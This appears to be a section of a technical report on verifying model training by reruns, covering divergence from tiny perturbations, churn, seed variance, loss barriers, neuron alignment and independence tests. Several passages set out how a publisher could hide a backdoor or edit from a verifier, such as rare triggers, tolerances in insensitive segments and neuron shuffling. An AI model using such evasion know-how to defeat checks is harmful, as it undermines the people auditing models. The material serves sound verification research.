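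In a 20-layer classifier trained for 25,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.01 per cent of the initial size led to a large barrier when applied at the start of training. Changing a single weight was enough, even though the change was well below hardware noise. By step 125 (0.5 per cent of the way through training), the same perturbations produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, only a perturbation of 10 per cent of the initial size produced any barrier.

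Training was more stable with a longer warm-up (the opening period in which the learning rate rises from a low value) and with a wider, shallower network. Even combined, these changes did not eliminate the barriers after perturbations at the start of training. According to the paper's main text, larger batches also improve stability, but its appendix reports higher barriers for them, so the effect of batch size is unclear.

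The growth of the differences also didn't fit the linear picture, in which growth can be exponential and the final distance is proportional to the initial perturbation. Neither the L2 distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and perturbations of very different sizes gave almost indistinguishable curves. A likely reason is saturation, where differences grow fast at first and then approach a ceiling, so a larger perturbation only reaches the ceiling sooner. Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

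Not every training recipe reaches that ceiling. The models that Srivastava and colleagues trained on different GPU types stayed close together to the end.

### Starting from a trained model

Many released models are fine-tuned, which means an existing model was trained further on a narrower task. Kwok and colleagues expected fine-tuning to be more stable than training from scratch, and for image classifiers it was, especially after longer pretraining.

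In language models, by contrast, longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model used for tasks such as classifying text, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the most heavily pretrained version had the largest barriers. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a text generator with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems, starting from checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion pretraining tokens. Longer pretraining sometimes reduced stability there too. In both models, earlier and larger perturbations led to larger barriers, as in image classifiers.

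Kwok and colleagues suggest that a heavily trained model may fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle. They did not test this explanation, and they averaged only two runs per setting. Still, a verifier who repeats only the fine-tuning of a released base model cannot assume that extensive pretraining has made the fine-tuning stable.

### Why two studies disagree about timing

Kwok and colleagues found that sensitivity drops sharply within the first 0.5 per cent of training, but Summers and Dinneen found a slower decline. They trained classifiers identically for a number of epochs, then let one source of variation act until the end. Starting the variation after 50 of the 500 epochs (10 per cent) gave almost as much spread in accuracy as starting it at the beginning, and later starts reduced the spread only gradually.

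The results most likely differ because the studies measured different things. A barrier between two networks indicates that they lie in separate valleys. Two networks in the same wide valley have no barrier between them, but their weights can still be far apart and their predictions can differ on individual inputs, which is enough to make accuracy vary. Small changes can therefore stop producing barriers early in training, while changes made much later still affect the final weights and predictions.

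One set of fine-tuned image classifiers in *The Butterfly Effect* was stable as measured by the barrier between runs, even though the runs' final weights were far from equal. A very small perturbation near the start of fine-tuning left the final weights 39.4 apart in L2 distance, with a barrier of 0.00. The same perturbation 10 per cent of the way through left them 38.0 apart, again with a barrier of 0.00.

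The studies also differ in that Summers and Dinneen introduced variation continuously, while Kwok and colleagues applied a single perturbation. This probably matters less, because earlier studies with continuous variation also found that barriers disappear after the first few epochs. Neither study measured both accuracy spread and barriers across the same starting times, so the explanation remains an inference.

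### Language-model pretraining

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) pretrained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. They then perturbed copies of its checkpoints and continued training each original and its copy on identical batches.

The result depended strongly on the checkpoint. After a weight perturbation of nominal size 0.00001 at step 2,000 and another 200 steps of training, the two models disagreed on the most likely next token in 35.7 per cent of cases and gave different answers to 16.2 per cent of benchmark questions. When both models generated text by always choosing the most likely token, only 0.8 per cent of the texts matched exactly. The average loss hardly changed, because in many of the altered predictions the leading tokens had been almost equally likely.

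The same perturbation at step 4,000 had far less effect:

| After 1,000 further steps | Perturbed at step 2,000 | Perturbed at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative distance between the weights | 0.39 to 0.40 | Below 0.015 |
| Disagreement on the most likely token | About 27% | 1 to 1.5% |
| Generated texts that matched exactly | 0% | 75% |

In two other runs with different seeds, the most sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500, so at least by this measure, sensitivity does not simply fall from the first step onward. Much of the variation followed the learning rate, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the eventual separation across ten checkpoints, compared with 0.64 for a sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues designed. However, all ten checkpoints came from a single run, and the late ones differed in more than learning rate.

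Perturbing the optimiser's state had as much effect as perturbing the weights. The optimiser, AdamW, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses both to set the next step. Runs resumed from checkpoints with identical weights but slightly different averages therefore diverge as well.

Liu and colleagues also continued training a version of OLMo with 1.5 billion weights. Small perturbations changed its most likely token in about 2.3 per cent of cases, both after 200 steps and after 1,000. About a third of its generated texts changed. This model was much less sensitive than the small one at its worst, but the experiment started from an already trained model, so it does not show how sensitive the model was early in pretraining. No experiment described here perturbed a full pretraining run of a model larger than this one.

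Damping the optimiser at sensitive moments greatly reduced the divergence. In the small model, token disagreement fell from 35.7 to 0.83 per cent, but the final loss rose from 3.92 to 4.03. A publisher could in principle use this method to make a run easier to verify, but the model would be slightly worse.

Differences in output can also shrink again later in training. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then all but the smaller ones slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster. The finding does not directly describe reruns with the same seed, but it suggests that the noise in a comparison of outputs depends on the model's size and on how far training has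 progressed.

### Comparing whole runs and late segments

When a verifier repeats a whole training run, rounding differences enter at the first step, when they can still lead the run to a different low-loss region, and they have the rest of training to grow. If they grow until they level off, the verifier can tell almost nothing about the size of the initial difference from the final distance between the runs.

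In the fine-tuned image classifiers above, a perturbation of 0.00001 of the initial scale near the start of training led to a final distance of 39.4. A perturbation 1,000 times larger led to 40.4, and repeats of that experiment varied by about 0.8. If the smaller perturbation represents rounding noise and the larger one represents a deliberate edit early in the run, the two are hard to tell apart by final distance.

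Replaying a short segment avoids most of this growth, and the learning rate is also usually lower late in a run. The verifier needs both the weights and the optimiser's running averages, since an error in either can spread to the other.

The tolerance also has to suit the segment. In Liu and colleagues' small language model, the same perturbation led to a distance more than 25 times larger when applied at step 2,000 than at step 4,000. Real hardware noise may not follow exactly the same ratio. But if a verifier sets one tolerance wide enough for the most sensitive part of a run, a publisher could hide an edit in a less sensitive part, where the tolerance is many times larger than the divergence that hardware noise causes.

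## How differently finished runs behave

When a rerun's weights end up far from the published ones, a verifier can still check whether the two models behave alike. Matching accuracy does not establish that they do, as the image classifiers described above showed.

### Prediction churn

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines prediction churn, the share of inputs on which two models disagree, as

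$$C(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[A(x_i) \neq B(x_i)]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if models $A$ and $B$ disagree on input $x_i$ and 0 if they agree.

Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly, an accuracy of 90 per cent. If they fail on the same 100 questions, churn is zero. If they share 60 errors, each model also fails alone on 40 questions, so they disagree on 80 and churn is 8 per cent. If they share no errors, churn is 20 per cent.

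*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn between two models cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, because they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Churn must also be at least the difference between their accuracies. Accuracy does not determine where churn falls between those limits. In the one-bit experiments, models were about 90 per cent accurate, so the upper limit was about 20 per cent. The measured churn was 10.5 to 10.7 per cent.

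Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate* (2016), used the term "churn" for a practical problem at companies that regularly retrain their models with new data. Ideally, retraining would change answers only to correct them, but it also introduces new errors that offset many of the corrections. They called these offsetting changes unnecessary churn and proposed reducing it by pulling each new model towards the previous one.

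In *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) reduce churn by changing the training target. The new model learns from a mixture of the correct label, with weight $\lambda$, and the old model's probabilities, with weight $1-\lambda$. They prove that this gives approximately the same solution as minimising error under a limit on churn. However, the new model can inherit the old model's mistakes. If the old model gave 0.8 to a wrong answer and 0.2 to the right one, then with $\lambda = 0.3$ the target is 0.56 for the wrong answer and 0.44 for the right one.

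Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, instead store and run both models and combine their predictions. Neither method helps a verifier. A rerun trained to imitate the published model would agree with it even if the publisher had edited that model's weights.

### Equal scores and unequal generalisation

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier added on top of BERT.

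On 9,815 test examples from the same source as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two models disagreed on 6.9 per cent of the examples. All 100 models were right on 6,526 examples and all were wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues used a second test, HANS, designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped, since a doctor visiting a lawyer does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On these swaps, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On sentences with an added prepositional phrase, it ranged from 4 to 76 per cent.

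The models varied less on passive sentences where the shortcut fails, all scoring between 0 and 4 per cent. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many equally good low points of the loss, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later, supporting finding that models that did well on sentences where the shortcut fails and models that did badly lay in separate regions of the loss.

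Even the small spread in ordinary scores can exaggerate the differences in quality between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* includes an experiment with 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-Base on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the whole population of similar sentence pairs. Most of the apparent variation therefore came from which examples were in the test set. For the larger BERT model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs really differed in quality.

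### Repeating the pretraining

McCoy and colleagues started all 100 of their runs from the same pretrained weights, and conjectured that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made this testable by releasing 25 BERT-Base models, each pretrained for two million steps with different initial weights and a different data order. Each pretraining run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. They also released 140 intermediate checkpoints, 28 from each of five runs.

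They then fine-tuned each model five times on a range of tasks and compared the models' answers in pairs. The two models in each pair had different fine-tuning seeds.

| Test | Disagreement, same pretraining seed | Disagreement, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Sentence implication (MNLI) | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| HANS examples where the shortcuts fail | 11.7% | 18.1% |
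| Sentence implication (RTE) | 25.7% | 27.0% |

Changing the pretraining seed increased disagreement on every test, most of all on HANS, as McCoy and colleagues had expected. On the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

Sellam and colleagues found a similar contrast in a test of gender bias, in which models had to work out which person a pronoun referred to in sentences about occupations. Accuracy was nearly constant across pretraining seeds, at 62.6 per cent with a variation of 1.2 points. The bias score, which measures how closely a model's errors follow the actual gender balance of each occupation, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A verifier would have missed this difference by checking only accuracy, but comparing bias scores could have led them to mistake an honest rerun for an altered model.

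The original BERT model did not fully match the reruns. On most tasks its score was within their range, but it beat all 25 at detecting duplicate questions and scored below them on SQuAD, a question-answering test. Reruns stopped at one million steps, the number reported for the original, matched it on SQuAD but scored lower than it on other tasks. Sellam and colleagues suggest that chance and differences in the training set-up could both be responsible. They used a newer version of the training text because the exact original was not available. A strict behavioural test could therefore have rejected the original model, even though there was no evidence that anyone had tampered with it.

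### The multi-bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues introduced the multi-bootstrap to separate the effect of a training procedure from chance. It accounts for variation from both the random seeds and the choice of test examples.

1. Make a table with one row per test example and one column per pretraining seed. Each cell holds that model's score on that example, averaged over fine-tuning runs if there are several.
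2. Draw columns at random, as many as the table has, and allow repeats. Some seeds will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Draw rows in the same way.
4. Average the scores in the selected rows and columns.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty in the original average.

When two procedures start from the same pretrained models, the researcher uses the same draws for both and records the difference between them for each draw. The p-value is the share of draws in which the difference has the opposite sign from the claimed improvement.

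Sellam and colleagues used this to test whether extra training on text with swapped male and female pronouns reduces bias. The mean bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261, with a p-value of 0.001. Full pretraining on the swapped text gave a score 0.064 lower than the extra training did. The p-value for this difference was 0.132 when they resampled both seeds and examples, 0.053 with examples alone and 0.005 with seeds alone, so ignoring the limited number of test examples would have made a doubtful result look statistically significant.

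The method estimates a procedure's average score, but a verifier usually has to judge a single model. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and seeds are the only source of uncertainty. With 25 seeds, a 95 per cent interval for the average would contain only about 30 per cent of new honest runs, so a verifier who used it as an acceptance range would reject the other 70 per cent. Tests based on many seeds must base their acceptance range on the spread of individual runs.

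### Pretraining seeds in text generators

BERT fills in missing words, whereas most current language models generate text one token at a time. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studies one such family, the openly released Pythia models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The researchers trained nine models with new seeds at each size, which gave 50 runs including the five originals. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and has 154 saved checkpoints. The seed controlled the initial weights and how the program shuffled documents and packed them into batches.

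With two exceptions, models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. To compare individual answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $c$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It rose to about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If answers are spread evenly over four options, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models disagree on 37.5 per cent of questions.

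The early peak in agreement came before the models did well on the tests. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models at first chose the same wrong answers. A release and a rerun can therefore agree closely because they share a weakness.

The two exceptions were the 410-million-weight models with seeds 3 and 4. Their loss jumped suddenly during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Their weight statistics, such as overall size and variance, diverged from those of the other runs long before their test scores did. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably from these statistics.

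Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers that went wrong without any tampering, which makes any behavioural tolerance harder to set. If a verifier leaves such runs out when setting the tolerance, an honest publisher with an unlucky seed may fail the check, but including them widens the tolerance for everyone.

Multiple-choice answers hide much of what a text generator computes, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares these probabilities directly:

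$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_s P(s)\,\log\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $s$, and the result is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities.

KL divergence and churn can rank the same pairs of models in opposite orders, so a verifier who sets a tolerance on one has not set a tolerance on the other. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.022, but the same token is more likely in both. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 in one model and 0.49 and 0.51 in the other, the KL divergence is only 0.0008, but the more likely token differs.

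*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares the final 410-million-weight models trained with seeds 1 to 9. The models from seeds 3 and 4 were much further from the other seven than those seven were from one another. KL divergence can therefore pick out an abnormal run, but it does not distinguish a training accident from an edit.

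Fehlauer and colleagues made the comparison described earlier by measuring KL divergence on 4,662 tokens of test text, with five seeds at each of the five model sizes. They link the phases they found to what the models were learning. Until about step 16, every model gave nearly equal probability to all tokens. The models grew more alike from step 16 to step 256, as they learned how common each token is. They then grew apart until step 2,000, as each began to use the preceding text in its own way. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

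The average loss fell throughout, so the models were improving even while they diverged. They ended close together on common tokens and on function words such as determiners and pronouns, but on rare tokens they ended further apart than they had been before training. The five seeds included seed 3, an outlier among the 410-million-weight models.

All these experiments changed the seeds, whereas a verifier would normally keep them fixed. For text generators, the closest comparison is the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues, where keeping the pretraining seed made the models only slightly more alike. Cross-seed results may therefore give a fair estimate of how much honest reruns would differ, at least when numerical differences have a whole pretraining run to grow. This is less certain for current frontier models, which are far larger than any in PolyPythias.

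### Comparing behaviour instead of weights

Average scores help detect large departures from the declared training. In PolyPythias, larger models consistently outperformed smaller ones regardless of seed, except on tests that were too hard for all of them. A verifier who could only send the model questions would therefore probably still catch a publisher who had substituted a much smaller one.

Targeted edits are harder to catch because honest runs often differ most on unusual inputs. If someone edited one of McCoy and colleagues' models to lower its accuracy on subject-object swaps from 60 to 10 per cent, both values would be within the range of honest runs. Even a test of subject-object swaps would therefore not reveal the edit.

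Ordinary tests can reveal a backdoor only if they happen to include its trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in a fraction $p$ of prompts, and the verifier draws $n$ prompts independently. Each prompt lacks the trigger with probability $1-p$, so the chance that at least one contains it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

For a 95 per cent chance, the verifier needs about $3/p$ prompts.

| Trigger frequency | Chance of a trigger in 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
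|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | 3 billion |

The publisher chooses the trigger and can make it extremely rare. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences. If prompts were 1,000 random tokens long, a particular sequence would appear in about one prompt in 125 billion, and a tester would need about 375 billion prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including it. Real text is not random, but a publisher can pick a sequence that hardly ever occurs in it.

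A verifier who encounters the trigger must also notice the changed answer among the honest disagreements. Suppose churn is 10 per cent, and the trigger appears in one prompt in 1,000 and always changes the answer. In 10,000 prompts, the verifier should expect about 1,000 honest disagreements, with a standard deviation of 30, and the backdoor would add only about 9. The verifier would need about a million prompts for the extra disagreements to reach three standard deviations, compared with the 3,000 needed to encounter the trigger.

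Even a million prompts would help only if the verifier knew the honest churn to within 0.09 percentage points, the amount the backdoor adds. In the one-bit experiments alone, churn differed by 0.2 points between sources of noise.

Reading the disagreements can work better than counting them. With 3,000 prompts, the models would disagree on about 300, and about three of those disagreements would come from the backdoor. A reader might spot those three if the answers were plainly harmful. Jiang and colleagues note that companies often already pay people to judge the cases where a new model disagrees with the old one. But reading would miss the rarest triggers, because no prompt in the sample would contain one.

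## Whether two runs end in the same region of weight space

A verifier who holds both sets of weights can also measure the loss barrier, the rise in loss along the straight line between them. A barrier near zero suggests that both models lie in the same low-loss region.

### The barrier test

The loss barrier between weights $W$ and $W'$ is

$$B(W, W') = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \big[\, L((1-\alpha)W + \alpha W') - (1-\alpha)L(W) - \alpha L(W') \,\big]$$

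where $L$ is the loss on a fixed set of examples. The test requires no training:

1. Measure the loss of both models.
2. Choose evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Kwok and colleagues used 11.
3. For each $\alpha$, mix the two lists weight by weight and measure the loss of the resulting model.
4. Subtract the two end losses, mixed in the same proportion.
5. Take the largest result.

One example is a network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons, which computes $v_1\max(0, w_1x) + v_2\max(0, w_2x)$. Its task is to output the absolute value of $x$, and the loss is the mean squared error on the inputs 1 and −1. Model A has $w = (1, -1)$, model B has $w = (-1, 1)$, and both have $v = (1, 1)$, so both give the correct output for every $x$.

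| α | Mixed w | Output for 1 and for −1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model A) | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 (model B) | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The barrier is 1, as high as the loss of a model that always outputs zero, even though A and B compute the same function.

Suppose someone edits model A by raising $v_1$ from 1 to 1.2. The edited copy outputs 1.2 for the input 1, and its loss is 0.02. Halfway between the original and the copy, the loss is 0.005, which is below the interpolated value of 0.01. The barrier is therefore zero, although the edited copy gives a wrong answer.

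### When the outcome of training settles

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used barriers to find out how early in training a network's final region is settled. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen step, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and image alterations. They measured the error rate at 30 points on the line between the finished copies. They counted the copies as connected, a property called linear mode connectivity, if the highest error rate was less than 2 percentage points above the average of the two copies' error rates.

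When the copies separated at the very start, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits. Copies that separated later ended up connected:

| Network | Task | Earliest separation after which copies stayed connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | Start of training |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
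| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that separate late also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after separation, with the learning rate schedule restarted. The barriers were the same. The percentages above come from test images. On ImageNet training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any separation time they tried.

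*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment and also measured curvature along the line. For copies that separated late, the loss stayed nearly flat but the curvature still varied, so two connected models can lie in parts of the region where the curvature differs.

These results make the barrier a poor test of a full rerun. Hardware noise acts from the first step, well before the region is settled, so a rerun may end up across a high barrier from the released weights even if the publisher was honest. If the verifier instead resumes from a checkpoint after the region is settled, the barrier should be close to zero, but it would also be close to zero if the publisher had ignored the declared data order from that checkpoint on. In Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-50, this test would leave the last 80 per cent of training unchecked.

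### Reordering neurons

Two models can still be connected by a curved path when there is a loss barrier on the straight line between them. Frankle and colleagues cite earlier work that found curved paths of nearly constant loss between independently trained image classifiers. Straight connections are less common. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), they typically require the two models either to share the early part of training or to have their neurons aligned.

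The toy example shows why alignment can help. Models A and B differ only in which neuron comes first, and swapping the two neurons of B turns it into A. In general, a layer computes a weighted sum for each of its neurons, and the next layer reads the results. If $P$ is a reordering (a permutation matrix), the changes

$$W_\ell \to P W_\ell, \qquad b_\ell \to P b_\ell, \qquad W_{\ell+1} \to W_{\ell+1} P^\top$$

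move the neurons of layer $\ell$ to new positions, along with their constant terms $b_\ell$, and make the next layer read each one from its new position. The output is the same for every input. A layer of 512 neurons has more than $10^{1166}$ such orderings. Two models can therefore be far apart in L2 distance and still be the same function, and a publisher can shuffle neurons at no cost to the model.

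Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three ways to find an ordering that brings one model into line with another:

- Matching activations: run the same examples through both models and pair the neurons that respond most alike.
- Matching weights: pair neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are most alike. An exact solution is computationally intractable, so the method improves one layer at a time until nothing changes. It needs no data and takes seconds to minutes.
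- Learning the ordering: search by gradient descent for the ordering that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint. This worked best but cost far more computation.

After alignment, they found no barrier between independently trained ResNet-20 classifiers on CIFAR-10, provided the networks were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, alignment lowered the barrier by 67 per cent. Alignment largely failed in narrow networks. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) likewise report that large barriers remain after alignment in ResNet-20 models of normal and double width. They credit a 2025 study with finding the first straight connections between transformers, the type of network behind current language models. That study used a broader class of symmetries than reordering.

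A failed alignment is weak evidence that two networks lie in different regions, because there are too many orderings of their neurons to search them all. A successful alignment shows only that those two networks are connected. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the existing evidence supports connections between pairs of networks, but not a single ordering per network that connects it to all the others at once. A verifier with one release and one rerun needs only the pairwise result, but a verifier who wants to see where a release falls among many honest reruns would have to align each pair separately.

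### Runs that start from identical weights

Two runs with the same seed begin with their neurons in the same order. If hardware noise only changed that order during training, a verifier could realign the neurons and compare the weights with a small tolerance.

Kwok and colleagues tested this on their ResNet-20 pairs, which differed only by a small perturbation during training. Alignment did not reduce the barriers at all. Weight matching usually at least reduces the barriers between networks with different initial weights, so they conclude that the perturbed networks had probably learned different functions. The networks' internal responses to the same images also differed more when the barriers were higher, which supports this conclusion. However, alignment often works badly on ResNet-20, and they acknowledge that a better method might still find a suitable ordering. For now, a verifier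 can't count on alignment to remove reproduction noise.

### Fine-tuned language models

Earlier studies of image classification found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end in one connected region. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied the fine-tuned BERT models of McCoy and colleagues and found that this is not always true for language.

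Lines in weight space between the five models that did best on the word-overlap sentences in HANS had low barriers on ordinary test sentences, as did lines between the five that did worst. Lines from one group to the other tended to have high barriers. The models that relied on the word-overlap shortcut therefore occupied a different region from those that did not.

Juneja and colleagues sorted all the models into groups using a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any part of the line between two models. If the loss at five evenly spaced points is 1.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0, the ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends. But the loss rises by 0.3 between the two low points, so the convexity gap is 0.3. The models formed two clusters under this measure, and a model's cluster predicted its HANS score much better than the sharpness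 of the loss around it did.

They found similar clusters in models fine-tuned to detect duplicate questions. As fine-tuning continued, some models near the boundary moved from the shortcut cluster to the other, while models near the centre of either cluster settled more firmly in it. Longer training would therefore not reliably bring two honest runs into the same cluster.

A verifier also can't use distance in place of the barrier in these models. Kwok and colleagues found that the two rose together in image classifiers trained from scratch but had little or no correlation in fine-tuned language models.

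### Why a small edit produces no barrier

The toy edit left no barrier, and small edits to large models usually don't either. If an edit moves the weights a distance $e$ and the loss has roughly constant curvature $c$ along that line, the loss differs from the interpolated loss by $-\tfrac{1}{2}c\,e^2\alpha(1-\alpha)$. If $c$ is positive, the barrier is zero. If $c$ is negative, the barrier is $|c|\,e^2/8$, reached at the midpoint. With $c = -1$ and $e = 0.5$, it is about 0.03, and an edit one tenth as long would have a barrier one hundredth as high. Measuring the barrier also fails to detect a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test examples.

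In practice, the verifier does not have the unedited original and can compare the release only with a rerun.

| Model compared with the release | Expected barrier |
|---|---|
| The original, before a small edit | Near zero |
| An honest full rerun with the same seeds | Often high |
| An honest continuation from a late checkpoint | Near zero |
| A continuation from that checkpoint with another data order | Near zero |

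A low barrier is thus evidence that two models share part of their training history, at least when nobody has aligned their neurons first. Neither a low barrier nor a high one is evidence of whether someone tampered with the release.

### Testing for shared ancestry

A barrier has no natural threshold for deciding that two models are related. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed tests that give a p-value instead. Their null hypothesis is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent, which is true if the models started from separately drawn random weights, regardless of how they were trained. Such models count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained to imitate the other's outputs.

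The tests work because standard initialisation and training treat all neurons in a layer alike, which makes every ordering of a trained model's neurons equally likely. A tester can therefore shuffle the neurons to produce equally probable versions of the model without retraining. In the simplest test, the tester measures the L2 distance between the two models, then shuffles the first model 99 times and measures the distance after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original distance is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. If it is the smallest, the p-value is 0.01.

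A faster version pairs each neuron in a layer of one model with a similar neuron in the other, and checks whether the pairs keep the original order. If neuron $i$ pairs with neuron $\pi(i)$ and the layer has $h$ neurons, the rank correlation is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (i - \pi(i))^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

If neurons 1 to 5 pair with neurons 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, in that order, the squared differences add up to 14 and $r$ is 0.3. If each pairs with its own counterpart, $r$ is 1, which has a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so a complete match by chance is practically impossible. The test then combines the p-values from all the layers.

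Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama-7B, Meta's openly released language model. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related by fine-tuning. The faster version gave each of the 69 a p-value below $10^{-307}$. These included pairs with Llemma, which its developers had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in the original training.

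Raw similarity was a much worse guide to whether models were related. Zhu and colleagues found that the output probabilities of two unrelated models were closer to Llama 2's than those of CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2. They also cite an earlier finding that raw L2 distance is sometimes larger between related models than between unrelated ones. Comparing the distance with the distances for shuffled copies solved that problem.

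A publisher can defeat these tests by shuffling a model's neurons after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test that uses two weight matrices in each block of a language model, called the gate and the up-projection. The model multiplies their outputs neuron by neuron, so a shuffle that preserves the model's function should have to reorder both matrices in the same way. The test matches neurons between the two models once with each matrix and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained any one of a model's 32 such layers from scratch. The test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated model pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be.

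### Common descent and faithful reproduction

Zhu and colleagues also trained two language models with 7 billion weights on the same data, with different initial weights and data orders. They found no sign of a relationship when they ran the tests at four checkpoints up to 18 billion tokens. This is correct, since neither model descends from the other, but it means that the tests can't distinguish an honest repetition with new seeds from an unrelated company's model.

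A rerun with the same seed starts from the same weights as the release, so the null hypothesis is false even if both parties are honest, and the tests would probably detect this. For two sets of weights with equal norms, a relative distance $d$ corresponds to a cosine similarity of $1 - d^2/2$. Chang and colleagues' first rerun was at a distance of 1.34 from the original, a similarity of about 0.10, while models with different seeds were at 1.42, a similarity of about zero. Across a billion weights, a similarity of 0.10 is far more than chance would produce.

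But an edited release would give the same result, since it too descends from the declared initial weights. Zhu and colleagues state that their tests do not distinguish between kinds of dependence, such as whether one model is a fine-tune of the other or both share an ancestor. A verifier needs to rule out any departure from the declared procedure, and a tiny p-value rules out only separate origins. Llemma still tested as related to Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of additional training, so a backdoor that takes a few thousand steps to train would not come close to making two related models test as unrelated.

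The tests are more useful for catching a false claim about the seed. If a release appears independent of a rerun from its declared initial weights, the publisher may have started from other weights. Before concluding this, the verifier should run the version of the tests that withstands shuffling, and confirm on honest pairs that the tests can still detect a shared seed after a full training run.

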